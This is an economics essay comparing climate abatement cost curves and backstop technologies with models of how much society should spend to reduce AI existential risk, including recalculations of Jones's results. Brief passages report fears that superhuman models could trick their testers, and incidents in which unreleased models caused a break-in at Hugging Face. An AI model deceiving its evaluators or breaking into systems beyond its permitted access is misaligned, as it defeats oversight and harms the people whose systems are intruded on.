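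In *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test*, Glanemann, Willner and Levermann (2020) based the damages in DICE-2013 on estimates of how temperature has affected past economic growth, and found an optimum of 2 °C of warming. Even larger damages changed the optimum little. They attribute this to total mitigation costs, which rise so sharply as the warming target approaches today's temperature that the optimum stays above that temperature however large the damages are.

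Very low targets are so costly mainly because Glanemann and colleagues, like DICE-2013, rule out large-scale carbon removal in this century. Without it, even a planner who cut all emissions tomorrow couldn't undo the warming that has already happened. This is a cost-side effect, but it has little to do with the exponent, since the last ton in DICE has a finite price. When Glanemann and colleagues varied the mitigation costs to match different technological futures, the median optimum stayed between 1.8 and 2.0 °C.

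The most systematic comparison is *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty* (van der Wijst, Hof and van Vuuren, 2021), which built a simple model similar to DICE and solved it for 405 combinations of assumptions from the literature. Damages explained 58 percent of the variance in the optimal temperature for 2100, the discount rate 15 percent, and the level of mitigation costs 14 percent. Replacing the model's quadratic marginal cost curve with a cubic one, which is like raising DICE's exponent from 3 to 4, changed the optimal temperature only a little.

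The 14 percent probably understates how much mitigation costs matter. Van der Wijst and colleagues gave their three damage functions equal weight but made the middle cost estimate 3.4 times as likely as either extreme, so high and low costs had less influence on the result. With medium damages and a low discount rate, the optimum can be as warm as 2.5 °C if mitigation costs are high, and 1.5 °C or less if they are low. The exponent seems to matter much less for the final temperature than for the cuts in any given decade.

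### Falling costs without a rising carbon price

A free first ton and falling costs are not enough to produce the ramp. The model in *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset* (Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner, 2024) has both features. Its marginal cost curve starts at zero, though it is exponential instead of a power function, and its costs fall by 1.5 percent a year regardless of what the planner does, which is faster than in DICE-2023. Yet with a discount rate of 2 percent, the best policy starts with deep cuts and a high carbon price that then falls, and warming stays just under 1.5 °C in 2100.

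The difference comes from how the models treat risk. DICE assumes a single known future, whereas the planner in this model doesn't know how severe climate damage will be and is strongly averse to the worst cases, in which warming could destroy half of world output or more. The planner therefore cuts emissions early as insurance. The carbon price later falls because abatement gets cheaper, not because the planner abates less.

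Part of the policy's strictness comes from a cheap cost curve. Bauer and colleagues took their costs from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. The most expensive options in that data cost $200 a ton, while DICE-2023's backstop price for 2030 is more than $600. So they tried a second curve that moved every option up a price bracket, with the most expensive at $400. Warming in 2100 still stayed below 2 °C at discount rates of 2 percent or less. The discount rate mattered at least as much as the cost curve. With the cheaper curve, a rate of 3 percent took warming above 2 °C, while a rate of 1.5 percent ended emissions immediately, which DICE-2023 would not allow because it limits how fast emissions can be cut.

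DICE's cost curve led to the advice to begin at once, to spread the work over decades and to cut about a third of emissions at a price of $90. The low starting price, its steady rise and most of the case for accepting 2.7 °C of warming came from the damages, the discount rate and the absence of catastrophic risk. A model of AI risk that uses the same curve will therefore not necessarily recommend spending that starts low and rises. Whether safety spending should start low depends on how the value of removing risk changes over time, and that value may be highest at the start if a catastrophe could happen soon.

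## Rewriting AI safety functions as cost curves

The main growth models of AI risk use different formulas from DICE's cost curve. In Jones's model, risk falls exponentially as safety spending rises. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate a power of the share of output that people consume. Both formulas give risk as a function of spending, so we have to invert them to compare them with DICE. The resulting curves differ from DICE's mostly at the ends, in the cost of the first and last bits of safety.

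### Jones's exponential curve

Let x be the share of GDP that society spends on safety each year. Jones gives the probability of extinction as

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0·e^(−αx)

- δ0 is the risk with no safety spending, 1 percent in the baseline.
- φ (phi) is the mitigable share of that risk, 0.5 in the baseline, so the mitigable risk φδ0 is half a percentage point.
- α (alpha) is the effectiveness of spending.

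Jones sets α indirectly, by asking what fraction of the mitigable risk society would remove by spending one full year's GDP on safety. The baseline answer is one half. The risk strikes after ten years, so a year's GDP is the same as 10 percent of GDP in each of those years, and e^(−0.1α) has to equal 0.5. That makes α equal to 10·ln 2, or about 6.93. (Jones also uses an approximation that would make α equal to 5. It is too rough for the baseline, because a year's GDP would then remove only 39 percent of the mitigable risk.)

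The mitigated fraction is m = 1 − e^(−αx). Solving for x gives the cost curve, and differentiating that gives the marginal cost:

x = −ln(1 − m)/α

marginal cost = 1/(α(1 − m))

With the baseline α, removing half of the mitigable risk costs 10 percent of GDP a year for ten years. Removing two thirds costs 15.8 percent, 90 percent costs about 33 percent, and 99 percent costs about 66 percent. Each further 10 percent of GDP halves the remaining mitigable risk, so a society that spent its whole output for a decade would still face about a thousandth of the original amount. In Gan's hazard function, each halving also takes a constant amount of input, but the input is months of research and the results accumulate as knowledge.

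US GDP is about $30 trillion. On Jones's curve, removing the first percent of the mitigable risk costs about $43 billion a year for ten years. Going from 98 to 99 percent costs another $3 trillion a year.

An exponential would be the right shape if every new safety measure caught the same share of the failures that earlier measures had missed, but Jones simply assumes this shape. The exponential also has no separate parameter for curvature. Changing α scales all costs up or down, but removing 90 percent of the mitigable risk always costs 3.3 times as much as removing half. Someone who thinks that early safety work is cheap and late work very expensive therefore can't express that by adjusting α. In DICE, the 90-to-50 percent cost ratio is 4.6 with an exponent of 2.6, and a modeler can change it by changing the exponent.

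### How Jones gets 15.8 percent

At the best level of spending, the last dollar costs as much well-being as it saves:

u′(c) = −δ′(x)·W

Here u′(c) is the well-being people get from one more dollar of consumption, −δ′(x) is how much one more dollar lowers the risk, and W is the value of surviving.

Jones values a life at 180 years of consumption. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left when the risk strikes 10 years from now, and Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year, so W is 180 × 0.75 × 0.99^10, or about 122 years of consumption. Removing all of the mitigable risk is then worth 0.005 × 122 = 0.61 of a year's GDP, since the model treats GDP and consumption as the same thing. This value plays the same role as the carbon price in DICE.

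Jones also assumes that an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone half as rich. With that assumption, the condition in terms of the cost curve is

1/(α(1 − m)) = 0.61·(1 − x)²

The left side is the marginal cost of mitigation, and the right side is its value, which falls as people give up more consumption. At zero spending, the marginal cost is 0.144 and the value is 0.61, so some spending is worthwhile. The two sides are equal at x = 15.8 percent of GDP and m = 0.666, which leaves a total risk of 0.67 percent. These are Jones's published baseline results.

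The two sides of the equation cover different lengths of time. Society gives up the 15.8 percent every year for ten years, but the equation compares the value of the lives saved with only one year's lost consumption.

According to Jones's slides, spending a year's GDP in the baseline reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Jones values a full percentage point at $100,000 per person, so this reduction is worth $25,000 per person but costs about $85,000, a year's GDP per person. The gap is larger for the optimal policy, which spends 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in total, while removing the mitigable risk completely would be worth only 0.61 years of GDP.

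The published figures almost certainly arose this way, because the equation with one year's cost also reproduces Jones's results for periods of five and twenty years (16.9 and 10.2 percent of GDP). This looks like an oversight in the calibrated model, since the rough calculation in the paper's introduction does spread the willingness to pay over ten to twenty years.

Counting all ten years of cost divides the right side by ten. The value of the first unit is then 0.061, less than its cost of 0.144, so the best policy in Jones's baseline is to spend nothing.

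There is still a case for spending after this correction. Dividing the right side by ten has the same effect as dividing δ0 by ten, so the corrected answer for any risk is the original answer for a tenth of that risk. Spending is worthwhile once the baseline risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. A risk of 5 percent justifies spending 8.3 percent of GDP a year, and a risk of 10 percent justifies the 15.8 percent that Jones reports for a risk of 1 percent. Jones chose 1 percent to be conservative, and cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

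The cost curve itself is unaffected, because it contains nothing about what survival is worth.

### Two kinds of constant elasticity

In the December 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the hazard rate as δ̄·A^α·x^β. A is the level of technology, and x is the share of output that people consume, so it falls as safety spending rises. To avoid confusion with Jones's x, let s be the share of output that society gives up for safety, and let H be the hazard with no safety effort at the current level of technology. Then

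hazard = H·(1 − s)^β

The elasticity is constant in consumption: whatever people consume now, cutting it by 1 percent lowers the hazard by about β percent. Spending can remove all of the hazard in this model, so m = 1 − (1 − s)^β, and the inverse is

s = 1 − (1 − m)^(1/β)

marginal cost = (1 − m)^(1/β − 1)/β

Trammell and Aschenbrenner require β to be greater than 1, which makes the cost curve convex, and set it to 2 in their simulation. With that value, halving the hazard costs 29 percent of output for as long as the hazard stays halved. Removing 90 percent of the hazard costs 68 percent of output, and removing 99 percent costs 90 percent. Removing all of it would take all output, which their planner never chooses because having nothing to consume is infinitely bad.

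For small amounts of spending, this curve is close to an exponential with β in place of Jones's α, so the first unit of mitigation is about 3.5 times as expensive as in Jones's baseline. The curves diverge as spending rises. Each halving of risk costs 10 percent of GDP in Jones's model, while successive halvings in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's cost 29, 21 and 15 percent of output. The later halvings take less output but are still a large sacrifice, because people have much less left to give up by then.

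A modeler could instead make the elasticity constant in safety spending. This is a natural choice if safety is a separate good that the economy buys, as it was in an earlier version of their model. If z is spending, and the hazard is h1 when spending is z1, then

hazard = h1·(z/z1)^(−η)

where η (eta) is the elasticity. Halving the hazard takes 2^(1/η) times the spending. At an elasticity of 1, that is twice as much, and at 0.2 it is 32 times as much. Cutting the hazard by 90 percent takes ten times the spending at an elasticity of 1 and 100,000 times at 0.2.

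These multiples don't apply to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's current formula, even though it also has a constant elasticity. With β equal to 2, a society that already gives up 1 percent of output would have to give up 30 percent to halve its hazard, or 30 times as much. A society that already gives up 10 percent would have to give up 36 percent, less than four times as much.

The form with η also makes the hazard infinite when spending is zero, so we can only measure the mitigated fraction m from some existing budget z1. The cost curve is then z = z1·(1 − m)^(−1/η). It scales with how much society spends today, which is hard to estimate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention an estimate of about $100 million a year in 2020 for spending aimed specifically at existential risk, but think it far too low, partly because it leaves out what society loses through regulation.

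Elasticities are also a problem in Jones's paper. Jones rewrites the condition for optimal spending as a product of three numbers: the elasticity of risk with respect to spending, the risk itself, and the value of life in years of consumption. With cautious guesses of 0.01, 1 percent and 180, Jones finds that safety spending should be at least 1.8 percent of consumption. However, the elasticity in the calibrated baseline is 0.275, far higher than the cautious guess.

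Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, compares a rough calculation, which suggests spending about $1,000 a person, with the calibrated model, which suggests 16 percent of $86,000, or nearly $14,000. The slides are dated 2023, although they discuss Jones's 2025 paper.

Most of that gap comes from the elasticity, which isn't constant on an exponential curve. On Jones's baseline curve, it is zero at zero spending, 0.01 at about 0.3 percent of GDP, and 0.03 at 1 percent. It reaches 0.275 only at the optimum of 15.8 percent. If it really were 0.01 everywhere, halving the risk would take 2^100 times the current spending, which is absurd. So even with a good estimate of the elasticity at today's budgets, we would know little about the effect of spending on the scale Jones considers unless we also knew the shape of the curve.

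### When the best policy is to spend nothing

The table compares the curves at their ends. Marginal costs are per unit of m, where one unit is the whole mitigable risk.

| Curve | Marginal cost of the first unit | Marginal cost of the last unit | Backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | Zero | The backstop price | Yes |
| Jones | 1/α, or 0.14 of GDP | Infinite | No |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | 1/β, or 0.5 of output | Infinite | No |
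| Constant elasticity in spending | Zero, starting from no spending | Infinite | No |

DICE's planner always abates something because the first ton is free, but in Jones's model the first unit of safety costs something. If removing the mitigable risk is worth less than that cost, later units aren't worth buying either, because they cost more, and the optimum is a corner solution at zero. Jones notes that this happens when the baseline risk is 0.1 percent. It happens even counting only one year's cost, since removing the mitigable risk is worth 0.061 of GDP and the first unit costs 0.144.

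Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner also spends nothing on safety at first, and this can last a long time. Spending begins when the yearly hazard times the value of the future, measured in years of consumption, exceeds 1/β. With β equal to 2 and a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the future would have to be worth more than 500 years of consumption for spending to begin. In their simulation, which puts today's hazard at about that level, the planner spends nothing on safety for about 25 more years, while the hazard keeps rising.

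They call this feature "potentially unappealing" and trace it to a missing Inada condition, which would require the first dollar of safety spending to reduce the hazard infinitely fast, or equivalently, the marginal cost of safety to start at zero. They point out that a small change to the hazard function near zero spending would make the planner start spending earlier without affecting the long run. Long-run outcomes, including whether civilization has any chance of lasting forever, depend on the opposite end of the curve, where people give up most of what they could consume. A modeler who cares mainly about this decade's budget should therefore focus on the shape of the curve near zero spending.

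It isn't obvious which assumption about the cheap end of the curve suits AI. Some precautions surely cost very little, which supports DICE's assumption that the first unit is free. But AI developers have commercial reasons to take the cheapest precautions anyway, and if the baseline risk already accounts for those, the planner has to start with more expensive ones. None of the curves in the table fits a young research field whose first few million dollars achieve little, because marginal cost only rises along each curve.

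Lashkari also points out that most proposals for reducing AI risk affect how fast AI develops, which makes it hard to separate safety spending from the decision about how much AI to have. If the first precaution is a short delay, people lose benefits by waiting, and that loss may be far from zero even when the safety budget is tiny.

### A DICE curve through Jones's baseline

To see how much the shape of the cost curve matters, we can replace Jones's curve with a DICE-type one and keep the benefits the same. The DICE-type results below are new calculations, not Jones's.

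The new curve is x = K·m^2.6, where x is the share of GDP spent each year, m is the share of mitigable risk removed, and the exponent comes from DICE-2023. Fitting the curve to Jones's baseline point, where spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year removes 66.6 percent of the mitigable risk, gives K = 0.158/0.666^2.6, or about 0.455. On this curve, removing all of the mitigable risk has a finite cost of about 45 percent of GDP a year for ten years.

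| Mitigated fraction | Jones's curve, share of GDP | DICE-type curve, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| 66.6% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| 90% | 33% | 35% |
| 99% | 66% | 44% |
| 100% | Impossible | 45% |

The marginal cost is 2.6·K·m^1.6, or about 1.18·m^1.6. Setting it equal to the value of mitigation, as before, gives

1.18·m^1.6 = 0.61·(1 − 0.455·m^2.6)²

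The solution is m = 0.574, which costs 10.7 percent of GDP a year instead of 15.8 percent. For a baseline risk of 0.1 percent, we replace 0.61 with 0.061 and get m = 0.156, which costs 0.36 percent of GDP. Jones's curve gives zero in this case.

These figures include only one year's cost, which was also Jones's mistake. The corrected answer for any risk is the uncorrected answer for a tenth of that risk, so we don't need to solve anything again.

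| Baseline risk, one year's cost counted | Baseline risk, all ten years counted | Optimal spending, Jones's curve | Optimal spending, DICE-type curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | Nothing | 0.4% of GDP |
| 0.5% | 5% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| 1% | 10% | 15.8% | 10.7% |
| 2% | 20% | 23.2% | 21.7% |

At Jones's baseline point, both curves have the same total cost, but the DICE-type curve is steeper. One more unit of mitigation there costs 0.62 of GDP, compared with 0.43 on Jones's curve, so the planner stops earlier. When the risk is small, the DICE-type curve leads to more spending because its first units are much cheaper. Removing the first percent of the mitigable risk costs about $86 million a year on the DICE-type curve, about one five-hundredth of the $43 billion on Jones's curve.

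The choice of matching point has little effect on the baseline result. Counting one year's cost, optimal spending is between 9 and 11 percent of GDP if the DICE-type curve meets Jones's at any mitigated fraction from 50 to 99 percent. The exponent matters more. At the original matching point, optimal spending is 14.2 percent of GDP with an exponent of 2 and 9.3 percent with an exponent of 3.

We could also choose the exponent so that the power curve matches both the cost and the marginal cost on Jones's curve at the baseline point. The exponent is then about 1.8, and optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP on both curves. Even with this match, the results differ when the risk is lower. At one tenth of the baseline risk, optimal spending is about 0.2 percent of GDP on the power curve and zero on Jones's.

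A single matched point therefore isolates the effect of the curve's shape, but it doesn't show which shape is right. It also adds no evidence about how much safety costs, because both curves depend on Jones's guess that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the mitigable risk. That guess concerns spending of trillions of dollars a year, so it is a poor guide to budgets in the millions. Spending $100 million a year for ten years would remove about 1 percent of the mitigable risk on the DICE-type curve and about 0.002 percent on Jones's.

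We can at least compare the costs of choosing the wrong curve. With a baseline risk of 1 percent and all ten years of spending counted, a planner who trusts Jones's curve when the DICE-type curve is true spends nothing and forgoes a net benefit worth 5.9 percent of one year's GDP. A planner who makes the opposite mistake spends 0.36 percent of GDP a year on safety, for a net loss of 2.1 percent of one year's GDP. A planner who thought the two curves equally likely would therefore do better to spend the 0.36 percent than to spend nothing.

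## Deciding whether there is a backstop

The DICE-type curve fitted to Jones's baseline gives a finite price for removing all mitigable risk, but Jones's own curve does not. DICE's finite price for the last unit comes from energy economics, where the backstop was originally a particular kind of machine.

### The breeder reactor

During the oil crisis of 1973, many people feared that industrial economies would run out of energy. In *The Allocation of Energy Resources*, Nordhaus (1973) worked out the cheapest way to meet the non-Communist world's energy demand over two centuries from limited stocks of oil, gas, coal and uranium. If every fuel eventually runs out, no plan can meet demand indefinitely. Nordhaus therefore included a "backstop technology", a set of processes that could meet all demand and had a "virtually infinite resource base".

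The backstop was the breeder reactor, which turns the common form of uranium into new nuclear fuel as it runs. Nordhaus assumed that it would generate electricity for about 1.06 cents a kilowatt-hour in 1970 dollars, roughly the same as a coal plant and twice as much as a gas plant. Aircraft and long-distance cars would burn hydrogen, which breeders would make by splitting water. The hydrogen would cost $5.46 per million Btu (a unit of heat), about four times as much as liquefied coal. In the cheapest plan, the switch to breeders began around 2020 and finished by 2120. Nordhaus left out solar power because the equipment cost perhaps a hundred times as much as a conventional power plant.

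The switch did not begin on schedule. In 1976 the US government backed away from breeder reactors because their plutonium could help other countries build nuclear weapons. Solar power later became one of the cheapest sources of new electricity. The energy economist Aviel Verbruggen finds the backstop concept inspiring but calls the choice of nuclear power as the backstop "unfounded".

Nordhaus seems to have been wrong about which technology would take over, but less wrong in expecting an abundant one. His guess of breeder reactors did have some engineering basis, since pilot plants were already running in 1973.

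### What the assumption does in a model

A backstop caps the price of energy at the backstop's own cost, however scarce oil becomes. Without a backstop, Nordhaus wrote, the planning problem has no solution and energy prices are infinite.

The backstop also determines prices long before anyone uses it. Suppose oil costs nothing to extract and will run out in 50 years, when the economy will switch to a backstop that supplies the same energy for $100 a barrel. Just before the switch, oil will sell for $100 too. Owners will keep some oil until then only if its price rises at the interest rate. At 10 percent interest, compounded continuously, today's price is therefore $100 discounted over 50 years, or about 67 cents. If the oil will run out in 25 years, today's price is about $8. Fouquet (2015), in *The Allocation of Energy Resources in the Very Long Run*, likewise describes what owners earn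 from scarcity as depending on the backstop's cost, the interest rate and the date of the switch.

Because the switch was so distant, the backstop's exact cost hardly mattered in 1973. When Nordhaus assumed that every technology that had not reached the pilot stage would cost a hundred times more, the price of refined petroleum rose by less than 10 percent. When he also assumed this for pilot-stage technologies, including the breeder, the price of gasoline slightly more than doubled. The economist Robert Solow, who commented on the paper, suggested the harsher test of delaying a technology by a century, which he argued is like multiplying its cost by 10,000.

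DICE is sensitive to the backstop price because the marginal cost of abatement at any given control rate is a fixed fraction of that price. The cost of the early tons therefore depends on the estimated cost of the last ton, which no economy has yet removed. With the DICE-2023 exponent, doubling the backstop price lowers the control rate by 35 percent at any given carbon price. An AI risk model that copies the DICE curve will have the same sensitivity, so its backstop price will affect its results even when little of the risk has been removed.

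### One price for many technologies

The backstop in DICE is no longer a named technology and may not exist yet, but Barrage and Nordhaus assume that it is "benign". The breeder reactor was not obviously benign. Solow worried about plutonium waste, and Nordhaus replied that the problem was a "Faustian bargain" rather than cost, because future generations would inherit a small risk of disaster. Nobody could judge the probability of disaster until long after making the bargain.

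A single backstop price also does not show how much the cost of moving to the backstop varies between uses. DICE-2023 uses one price for power stations, aircraft and cattle. In the 1973 results, moving to the backstop raised the price of electricity by 57 percent and the price of energy for cars about thirtyfold.

Carbon removal fits the formula particularly badly. DICE-2016 treats removal as a control rate above 100 percent, which the model allows from 2165 and caps at 120 percent. *Optimal climate policy with negative emissions* points out that this gives the planner a perverse reason to raise output just to increase removal. Net emissions are baseline emissions times 1 − μ, where μ is the control rate, so once μ exceeds 1, a bigger or dirtier economy removes more carbon.

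Even the first ton of real carbon removal is expensive, because capturing and storing carbon takes energy. Beyond a certain quantity per year, the cost becomes effectively infinite, since only some methods are ready for large-scale use. The air-capture machines in the invented example were a backstop because they had no such limit.

When removal has its own cost curve, the best policy takes about 60 years instead of 45 to cut industrial emissions by 80 percent, yet warming eventually settles near 1.1 °C instead of 2.3 °C. By the end of the century, the planner removes almost as much CO2 each year as the world now emits. *Optimal climate policy with negative emissions* also warns of moral hazard: governments might slow emissions cuts because they expect to remove carbon later, and then never build the removal industry. Any model with a future backstop carries this danger, since it can make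 waiting look safe.

Barrage and Nordhaus give a reasonable defense of their backstop price. They note that it is high compared with some estimates for renewables or carbon capture. They also derived it from scenarios in which detailed energy models reach zero net emissions, by estimating the marginal cost of getting there. The price therefore summarizes a mix of technologies, and the modeler doesn't need to know which one will eliminate the last ton of net emissions.

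That answers the complaint about the missing name fairly well, but it is weaker evidence that the backstop could grow without limit. The estimate may also be optimistic, because it leaves out models that can't reach zero emissions and so produce no price.

### Candidates for AI risk

AI risk modelers have no scenarios from which to take a backstop price, but they can still ask whether anything could serve as a backstop. It would need to have a known price, work on every AI system however capable, and leave almost no risk.

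The most attractive candidate is a verified alignment method, meaning a procedure that reliably makes an AI system pursue its developers' intended goals, with proof that it has worked. Such a method might be cheap to copy between systems, and society would keep the benefits of AI, much as solar power still provides electricity. But nobody has one, so it has no price. It is also unclear whether a method proven on today's models would work on much stronger ones. In the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) quotes a researcher who expects models smarter than people to trick them successfully. If so, testing would become less reliable as failures became more dangerous. Relying on such a method would be another Faustian bargain, with a failure probability that nobody can judge in advance. Even a perfect method would leave the risk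 that people deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe.

Permanent non-deployment means that a developer trains a powerful model but never releases it. The cost is easier to estimate, since it is mostly lost revenue and whatever customers would have gained, but some risk remains. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company can also keep using an unreleased model for its own research, which may produce a more dangerous one. Non-deployment by one developer also does nothing about other developers' models.

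An enforced halt to capability growth comes closest to a backstop. Governments would forbid building AI systems more capable than existing ones. A halt requires no scientific discovery, and it would stop the risk from growing with each new generation of models.

However, a halt to AI research would leave the risk from existing systems, which people could still misuse or combine in new ways, and from rivals who cheat. Partial coverage could also be worth much less than in climate policy, where countries responsible for 90 percent of emissions can eliminate that 90 percent by themselves. If developers responsible for 90 percent of AI research stop, the rest may still build the system that causes the catastrophe, though probably later.

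### The price of stopping

A climate backstop supplies the same energy more cleanly, whereas a halt to AI supplies no substitute for the AI it prevents. The price of a halt is therefore whatever people would have gained from that AI. The model in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) can be used to calculate this price, although it was designed for deciding when to stop AI. The figures below come from Jones's 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*.

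In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10 percent for each year that society runs it, but also carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption. A 1 percent risk therefore costs the equivalent of 6 percent of consumption, less than the 10 percent gain, so running AI is worthwhile. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. Society should stop running AI when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the risk then costs as much as AI adds.

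When society should stop depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, measured by a curvature parameter, γ (gamma). With γ equal to 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone twice as rich, and society should stop after 4.5 years and accept a 4 percent risk of extinction. With γ equal to 1, it should continue for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the risk is 2 percent a year instead, society should never start, for either value of γ.

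This version overstates how much is lost by stopping AI, because it assumes the economy doesn't grow without it. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a commentary for effective altruists, adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. In the case where this changes the result most, the optimal length of time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15.

Jones includes the same 2 percent growth in a richer version, where society either adopts AI permanently, facing the whole extinction risk at once, or never adopts it. Adoption is worthwhile if the risk is below a cutoff. Giving up AI loses as much well-being as accepting an extinction risk equal to that cutoff. The table also converts each cutoff into years of today's consumption for each person now alive, using new calculations from Jones's welfare formula, which includes the well-being of later generations.

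| γ | Cutoff if AI only raises growth to 10% | Price of a halt | Cutoff if AI also halves death rates | Price of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 189 years | 57% | 467 years |
| 2 | 4.9% | 17 years | 29% | 133 years |
| 3 | 1.9% | 6 years | 27% | 114 years |

The highest price is almost eighty times the lowest, so a halt doesn't have a known price the way DICE's backstop does. Medical benefits make a large difference because longer lives, unlike extra consumption, don't lose value as people get richer.

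The price of a halt may be infinite. If AI led to unlimited consumption, the cutoff would be only 7.1 percent with γ equal to 2, because well-being then has a maximum. With γ equal to 1 or less, well-being has no maximum, so society would accept any risk short of certain extinction and a halt would have an infinite price. Jones finds this result unappealing, which is one reason to prefer higher values of γ.

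These calculations treat a halt as free to enforce and safe. Jones sets aside the question of how to achieve one. If a halt left a 2 percent risk of extinction, the 4.9 percent cutoff would rise to 6.8 percent, because halting would no longer remove all of the risk. A halt would also be harder to enforce if countries disagreed about how much risk justifies one. Jones observes that poorer people have more to gain from growth and should be more willing to gamble, so poor countries would have less reason to join a halt than rich ones.

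### A model without a backstop

Jones's 2025 model of safety spending assumes there is no backstop. In the baseline, φ, the mitigable share of the risk, is one half, so no amount of spending can remove the other half. The mitigable half has no backstop either, so setting φ to 1 would make all of the risk mitigable without creating a backstop.

The remaining half may still be avoidable, but Jones rules out stopping in that paper by assuming that society will develop AI. It is therefore better to read φ as the share of the risk that spending can remove while development continues. In the earlier model, by contrast, society could stop AI but could not pay to make it safer.

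Combining the two models can reverse the recommendation. At a baseline risk of 10 percent, optimal spending in the corrected version of the 2025 model is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 6.7 percent. With γ equal to 2, as in the 2025 model, and no medical benefits, adopting AI is worthwhile only if the risk is below 4.9 percent, so the planner would do better to stop than to pay for safety and go ahead. If AI also halves death rates, the cutoff rises to 29 percent and going ahead is better. The value placed on the future differs somewhat between the two papers, so the comparison is rough, but leaving out the option to halt clearly can matter more than the shape of the spending curve.

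Some employees of AI developers doubt that spending can solve the safety problem. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and reported in November 2026 that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Researchers had found no technical way to control these models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

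OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had delayed training a recent model in order to improve security.

This is evidence about opinions, not an estimate of what a fix would cost, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Still, people close to the problem disagree about whether a fix exists, which is a reason not to give a model of AI safety spending a backstop price simply because DICE has one. Both companies' replies also list delay as a safety measure, so a model that includes only safety research would leave out part of what they say they are prepared to do.

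### When the modeler is unsure

A modeler who doesn't know whether there is a backstop should build one version of the model with a backstop and one without, and give each a probability. The modeler should then calculate how well each policy does in both versions, weight the results by the probabilities, and choose the policy with the best average. Averaging the two backstop prices won't work, because the price is infinite in the version without a backstop, which makes the average infinite too.

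Suppose the planner in the example above must choose now between a permanent halt and going ahead. Going ahead leaves almost no risk if a verified alignment method is available in time, and a 6.7 percent risk if not. With no medical benefits, going ahead is better only if the chance that the method will be available is at least 27 percent when γ is 2, or at least 72 percent when γ is 3. Counting the cost of the method and of other safety spending would raise both figures. If AI halves death rates, going ahead is better even with no chance of finding the method.

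Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until society can lower the risk, and a delay is worth more if it could reveal whether the backstop exists. But decision-makers may not want to wait. In the discussion of Nordhaus's 1973 paper, Arnold Packer pointed out that when a backstop is doubtful, oil owners want to sell before a cheap substitute arrives, while society should save oil in case it never does. AI developers may have a similar reason to hurry if they expect competitors to catch up, although everyone would bear the consequences if no safety method arrived.

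The two versions may also need different discount rates. Nordhaus used 10 percent a year, roughly the return on investments in an economy that could keep going indefinitely. Without a backstop, running out of energy would mean extinction, and Nordhaus considered a high rate "definitely inappropriate" in that case. If an AI modeler uses the return on ordinary investments as the discount rate in both versions, the version without a backstop will give too little weight to the future that a catastrophe would destroy.

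## Setting the level of the curve

The exponent determines how the cost of the last unit compares with the cost of the first, but the modeler still needs at least one dollar figure to set the height of the curve. Climate economists take that figure from engineering estimates and energy models, some of which are now old enough to compare with real prices. Economists who model AI risk have neither source, so they use their own judgment.

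### Two ways to price abatement

The more intuitive method is to list every way of cutting emissions and rank them by cost. The invented table of gas leaks, coal plants and vehicles was a short list of this kind. Engineers estimate how many tons each option could remove and what each ton would cost. They then draw each option as a bar, with its width showing the tons and its height showing the cost per ton, and line the bars up from cheapest to most expensive. The consulting firm McKinsey published the most famous example in 2009, with projections for 2030.

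The height of a bar is the difference between two costs, which makes it very sensitive to both. Suppose a coal plant produces a megawatt-hour of electricity for $50 and emits one ton of CO2, while a wind farm produces the same electricity for $80. Replacing coal with wind then costs $30 per ton of CO2 avoided. If the cost of wind power falls by a quarter, to $60, the cost of abatement falls by two thirds, to $10 a ton. If wind power costs less than $50, the cost of abatement is negative. Changes in coal prices and interest rates can change the bar's height just as much.

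The other method starts from a detailed energy model, which simulates power stations, vehicles and factories. Modelers run it with a range of limits on emissions, record the carbon price needed to meet each limit, and fit a smooth curve to the results. Barrage and Nordhaus based DICE-2023's $515 backstop price on ENGAGE, a study of this kind that used several detailed models. The price is for 2050 because that is the earliest year in which most of the models can reach net-zero emissions.

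A curve fitted to the results of detailed models avoids some bookkeeping errors, because those models count the closure of each coal plant only once. However, it inherits their assumptions about future technology. It may also fail to reproduce their results when conditions differ from the original runs, such as when other countries change their climate policies.

### What ranked lists get wrong

Kesicki and Ekins (2012) argue in *Marginal abatement cost curves* that policymakers should treat the curves as one tool among several. They object that the curves omit the side benefits of cutting emissions, handle uncertainty poorly and rest on assumptions that readers can't easily check. Lists that assess each option separately have further problems, including double counting, inconsistent baselines and neglecting how people behave.

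Interactions between options are the easiest problem to see. Suppose a town's power plant emits 20 tons a year. Efficient appliances would cut electricity use by a quarter and remove 5 tons, while solar panels would replace the plant and remove all 20. Once the panels are running, the appliances have no emissions left to remove, but a list that assesses the two separately would count 25 tons of reductions from a plant that emits only 20.

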